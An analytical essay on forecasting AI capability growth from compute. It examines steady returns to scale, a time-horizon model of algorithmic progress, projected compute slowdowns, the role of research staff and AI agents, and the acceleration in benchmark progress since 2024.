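The bitter lesson gives no rate of progress, so forecasters need another way to predict dates from compute. They usually assume that returns to scale are steady, meaning that multiplying effective compute by a given factor keeps adding the same amount to measured ability. If going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP added ten points to the best model's score on some index, going to 10^27 should add another ten.

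Steady returns to scale here means steady gains in what a model can do, not in its prediction error. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers a model's loss by less than the one before, so smaller and smaller reductions in loss must keep producing equally large gains in ability.

The claim also differs from what economists call constant returns to scale, where a firm that doubles all its inputs doubles its output. If every doubling of effective compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete by 37%, returns are steady in the forecaster's sense, although an economist would call them diminishing.

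Whether returns look steady depends on the measure of capability, since rescaling the axis can make any rising curve look straight. Forecasters therefore have to choose the measure before they look at the curve. Most use either METR's time horizon, counted in doublings, or the Epoch Capabilities Index, counted in points.

### From compute to time horizon

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker give the most explicit version of the argument in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start by assuming that time horizon depends only on effective compute:

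**Y = F(A × C)**

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the algorithmic factor, and F can be any smooth function. They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments:

**dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ**

E is experimental compute. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

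**growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E**

Growth here means the yearly change in the natural logarithm, so 1.2 is a 3.3-fold increase a year. In this model, algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only because experimental compute keeps growing. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so progress would gradually fade if compute stopped growing. By the paper's estimate, the adjustment to a new rate takes only months because compute is growing so fast.

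Finally, the model gives training and experiments fixed shares of R&D compute, so that both grow at the same rate. The result is:

**growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute**

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. OpenAI's R&D compute and METR's time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. If the model is right, γ must then have been constant too, which is steady returns in an exact form. Halving the growth of R&D compute would halve the growth of the time horizon.

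The assumption that experiments and training take fixed shares of R&D compute matters more than it seems to. An appendix shows that the result holds without it if experiments' share is λ/β times training's share. The paper sets λ/β at 0.95, so the shares would have to be nearly equal, but final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Suppose training compute stays flat for a year, roughly as it did with GPT-5, while experimental compute triples. Forecasting from total R&D compute then gives almost twice as much progress as entering the two kinds of compute into the model separately.

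### A test on two families of models

Checking whether γ is constant requires models that differ in training compute but not in algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used two families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from scores on standard benchmarks.

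This gave them 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted one slope to all 30, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. But the points flattened at the top, where the largest models did worse than the line predicted.

One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the 405-billion-parameter model had about a fiftieth as much text per parameter as the 8-billion one. The three researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with its effective compute, the smallest amount that would have reached the same loss with the best balance of text and parameters. The R² rose to 0.949. The slope was about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

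They call this evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from two families and some curvature remains. When they let the slope change with compute, it declined as compute grew, and the R² rose again, to 0.972.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same Llama 3.1 models score 115.4 with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 with 70 billion and 129.0 with 405 billion. All three were trained on the same text, so compute grew roughly in proportion to parameters. Scores therefore rose about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute between the first two models, and fewer than 5 between the last two. The uncertainty on each score is several points, but the gains shrink between the same models as in the time-horizon data.

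So returns looked steadier after correcting for the fact that the amount of text had not grown. A developer that adds only compute should expect something like the uncorrected curve, which flattens.

The slope also allows a rough consistency check. Multiplying it (0.454) by 1 + λ/β (1.95) gives 0.89, so the time horizon should grow slightly more slowly than R&D compute. In OpenAI's history the two grew at nearly the same rate. The model's estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year also matches an earlier estimate based on loss. But the 95% confidence interval for the model's estimate runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so many other estimates would also have been consistent with it.

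### What happens if compute slows

Forecasters care about the model mainly because they doubt that compute can keep growing at its recent rate. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that developers would soon have to wait longer for each increase. A company can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately, and buying up to $1 billion of them takes about six months. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build, and a $300 billion purchase may require new chip factories, which take four to five. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait.

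Investors also have less reason to commit money before they see what the last increase earned, and longer waits delay that information. On the old trend, OpenAI's compute would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but with longer waits Epoch put the date at 2035. That implies growth of about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, roughly half the old rate on a log scale.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. On this path, models can do one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033 rather than 2029, and with 80% success seven years later than if the old trend had continued.

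Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require falls in the slow period. If growth halves three years from now, a milestone that was two years away is unaffected, one that was five years away takes seven, and one that was ten years away takes 17. Diminishing returns lengthen the delays, since each level of ability then needs more compute. In the version with a declining slope, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

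The slowdown had not started by the end of 2025. OpenAI's stock of compute grew about 4.5-fold that year by Epoch's later estimate, although its spending on compute grew only 2.4-fold. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini business, grew their revenue 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Faster revenue growth pays for more chips, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to build a factory.

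### What leaving out staff costs

The basic model has no researchers in it. An appendix to the paper adds them by replacing experimental compute with a mix of compute and labor, in which labor has weight α:

**growth of Y = γ × [(1 + (λ/β)(1−α)) × growth of compute + (λ/β) × α × growth of labor]**

We can use this formula to estimate the error from using compute as a proxy. Suppose λ/β is 1 and labor and compute have equal weight, so α is 0.5. Suppose also that R&D compute grows by 1.2 log units a year and staff by 0.4 (about 1.5-fold). The bracket is then 1.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.0. If compute growth halves to 0.6 and staff growth doesn't change, the bracket is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

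Progress therefore falls to 55% of its old rate, whereas a forecaster who counted only compute would predict 50%. A milestone five years away at the old rate would take 9.1 years instead of the predicted ten. That error is small compared with the others in a compute-centric forecast. If hiring slows in proportion to compute, which is likely if both depend on the same investors, there is no error.

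With its own estimates, the paper finds a 45% drop in the growth of the time horizon instead of 50%. It sets α, the labor share, to 0.67 and cites Ho and Whitfill, but their 67% is the compute share. Using 0.33 instead makes the drop about 47%, which doesn't change the conclusion. Staff growth matters a little more. The appendix uses 1.6-fold a year, but Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's at 2.3-fold, which makes the drop about 40% if α stays at 0.67.

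The result changes if AI agents take over the research labor when compute growth halves. If the agents get a constant share of compute, and the compute each one needs again falls 2.5-fold a year, their number grows 4.6-fold a year, or 1.52 log units, even after the slowdown.

| What grows while compute growth falls from 1.2 to 0.6 | Growth of labor | Progress relative to the old rate |
|---|---|---|
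| Staff, slowing in proportion to compute | 0.2 | 50% |
| Staff, at the old rate | 0.4 | 55% |
| AI agents | 1.52 | 83% |

The last row goes beyond the paper, whose main model assumes that labor never limits progress. It also depends on agents doing a researcher's whole job. But it shows where the compute proxy could fail badly. A forecaster would predict that progress would fall to half its old rate, when it would actually continue at most of that rate.

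### Faster progress since 2024

The model rests on the observation that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) has since revised its measurements, using more tasks and different software to run them, and the rate no longer looks constant.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Growth a year | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
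| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold | 89 days | 17-fold |

Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR has timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Still, growth on the old tasks since 2024 was also much faster than the long-run trend.

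If the time horizon still grew at about the same rate as R&D compute, developers must have been increasing their R&D compute 10-fold to 17-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, and its spending on R&D compute grew less than twofold. Compute growth didn't speed up nearly enough to explain the change.

If γ instead stayed at 0.454 while training compute grew 4.6-fold a year, algorithms would have had to improve about 36-fold a year on the old tasks and about 120-fold on the new ones, compared with 3.5-fold before. Few people would call all of that algorithmic progress. The factor A is whatever the other terms leave unexplained, so it also includes better data, new kinds of training, and compute that models use while answering.

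Growth in the best score on Epoch's index sped up at about the same time, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI. The compute used in the largest training runs grew at a fairly steady 4.6-fold a year throughout, so each tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of about 12 points in the first period and about 23 in the second.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this kind of break is real. The researchers fitted eight curves to early data on each of four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher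 and rose two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

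Returns were therefore fairly steady along each line but changed from one line to the next. A forecast that added 8 points a year to GPT-4's March 2023 score of 126 would have predicted about 152 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, which the forecast would not have reached until about 16 months later.

Forecast dates depend on how quickly the time horizon doubles. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take five more doublings. At 89 days per doubling, models would get there in early 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth is due to start slowing. At 196 days, they would get there in mid-2028, around the time the slowdown begins. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the number of doublings needed could be about one higher or lower.

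### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

Epoch doesn't attribute the faster trend to any single change. Within a few months, developers started using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, and their models began to write out long chains of reasoning.

Some pairs of models show the combined effect. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its V3 model and released it less than a month later. In Epoch AI's table, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. Alibaba released two versions of the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the one that reasons at length scores 5.7 points higher than the one that doesn't. The frontier of non-reasoning models has risen by about 6 points a year, so each gain equals about a year of that progress.

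A forecaster who counts total training compute will misread gains of this kind. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning, then raises reinforcement learning to 100. Total compute roughly doubles, from 101 units to 200. If a proportional increase in reinforcement learning helps as much as one in pre-training, as Epoch's account of GPT-5 suggests, the 100-fold increase makes the time horizon about eight times as long. At the old return, doubling total compute would have lengthened the time horizon by 37%.

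This can happen only once, so the fast line should bend back towards the slower one as reinforcement learning takes up more of developers' compute. But Epoch AI finds that the frontier advanced in a straight line, at 14 points a year, from September 2024 into the summer of 2026. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or another source of progress replaced it as that room ran out.

Compute at answer time is a separate input. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more compute on each answer. On Epoch's index, the Pro version of GPT-5 beat the ordinary one by 0.3 points, and the gap was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. The uncertainty on each score is about as large as the biggest gap, though the Pro version scored higher every time.

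A forecast based on training compute, or even on all R&D compute, leaves out the compute used to answer each query. Users pay for that compute with every answer, so a gain in measured ability that depends on it may arrive before most users can afford it.

### A second acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examines Anthropic's internal data. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

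If that is right, the speed-up contradicts the assumption that compute alone drives algorithms. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates the AI contribution at about 80%, with great uncertainty. It also reports two of METR's caveats: the index favors easily checked tasks, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes METR as saying that other causes "likely played a large role" in late 2025.

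The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR overlooked a different kind of compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments as well. He uses this formula:

**speed of software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45**

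If AI doubles research labor and nothing else changes, software progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. If Anthropic also doubles its R&D compute, progress becomes twice as fast, and labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. He adds that this is a reason to favor regulations that limit R&D compute.

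His argument starts from an incentive, so he needs figures for how much R&D compute Anthropic actually added. Tom's Hardware estimates that spending on R&D compute grew at least 4.9-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but there is no comparable figure for the year before. How much of the gain to credit to AI is also partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful, one could credit the whole gain to AI.

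Tadepalli's formula and the time-horizon model seem to disagree about how compute affects progress. In Tadepalli's formula, a higher level of R&D compute means faster progress, while in the time-horizon model, only faster growth in compute does. They agree over short periods, because a sudden jump in experimental compute also speeds up algorithmic progress at once in the time-horizon model. The effect then wears off as improvements become harder to find. So a one-time increase in R&D compute at Anthropic could explain one fast year, but it wouldn't be a reason to expect another.

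### The case that scaling is fading

Some researchers drew the opposite lesson from the same years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that the period in which developers could rely on scaling was ending and that progress would again depend on research. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued that the link between compute and performance is weakening, and points to small recent models that beat much larger older ones.

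Epoch's table has many cases of a later model outscoring an earlier one that was pre-trained with more compute. Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, scores 111.7, while Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, released seven months later, scores 116.3. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scores 142.0 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, although OpenAI used 100 to 200 times as much compute to pre-train GPT-4.5 as DeepSeek used to pre-train R1.

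The first comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the algorithmic factor already accounts for newer models needing less compute. The claim of steady returns is about models built with the same methods, and among those the larger model still does better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, beats the 8-billion one by 6 points. The R1 comparison is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4.5 was only three months older. But R1 had reasoning training and GPT-4.5 did not, and a developer could give the larger model the same training.

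None of this shows that returns to pre-training have held steady. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4 with perhaps 14 to 29 times the compute, or 8 to 10 points per tenfold increase. Before April 2024, frontier models as a whole gained about 12 points for each tenfold increase in the compute used for the largest runs. Both figures include gains from better algorithms, so compute alone contributed less in each case. One model is weak evidence, but it fits Sutskever's view that returns to pre-training had weakened by 2025.

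The strongest reply to Sutskever is that the index kept rising at about 14 points a year after he said this. That answers someone who expected progress to stall, but his point was about where progress would come from. If it came from reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research, he was at least partly right. In that case, a forecaster can be right about the trend for the wrong reason, which becomes a problem when compute and research stop growing together.

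### What a fitted return contains

Suppose ability depends on compute (C), staff (L) and data (D):

**ln Y = a ln C + b ln L + d ln D + constant**

If staff and data have always grown in fixed proportion to compute in logarithms, say m and n times as fast, a forecaster who plots ability against compute alone finds a straight line with this slope:

**a + bm + dn**

Let a be 0.25, b be 0.3 and d be 0.1, and let staff and data each grow half as fast as compute. The slope is then 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45, the line fits perfectly, and returns look steady. Ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if developers keep hiring and collecting data as before. If a developer adds only compute, the horizon becomes 1.8 times as long, but the data used to fit the line don't show this difference.

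The same problem arises with headcount in place of compute. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, according to the paper's appendix, and the time horizon grew about 3.6-fold. Both grew exponentially, so the time horizon rose by about 2.7% for every 1% increase in staff. A forecaster could use that ratio to forecast from headcount and fit the past as well as the compute-centric forecast does. Two quantities that grow exponentially always have a constant ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other.

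The test on Llama and Qwen avoids much of this problem, because models in the same family share their algorithms and the staff who developed them, so 0.454 is closer to a return on compute alone. The forecast instead multiplies the future growth of OpenAI's compute by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth, and that ratio includes the effect of everything else that grew at OpenAI. The forecast is therefore sound only if all the inputs slow together. The same limit applies to any forecast based on the correlation claim, including Epoch AI's, which expects slower compute growth to slow AI progress because compute is "strongly correlated with model capabilities".

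METR saw some figures from Anthropic that could help separate the inputs, including headcount, training compute in several areas, and past gains in algorithmic efficiency. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.
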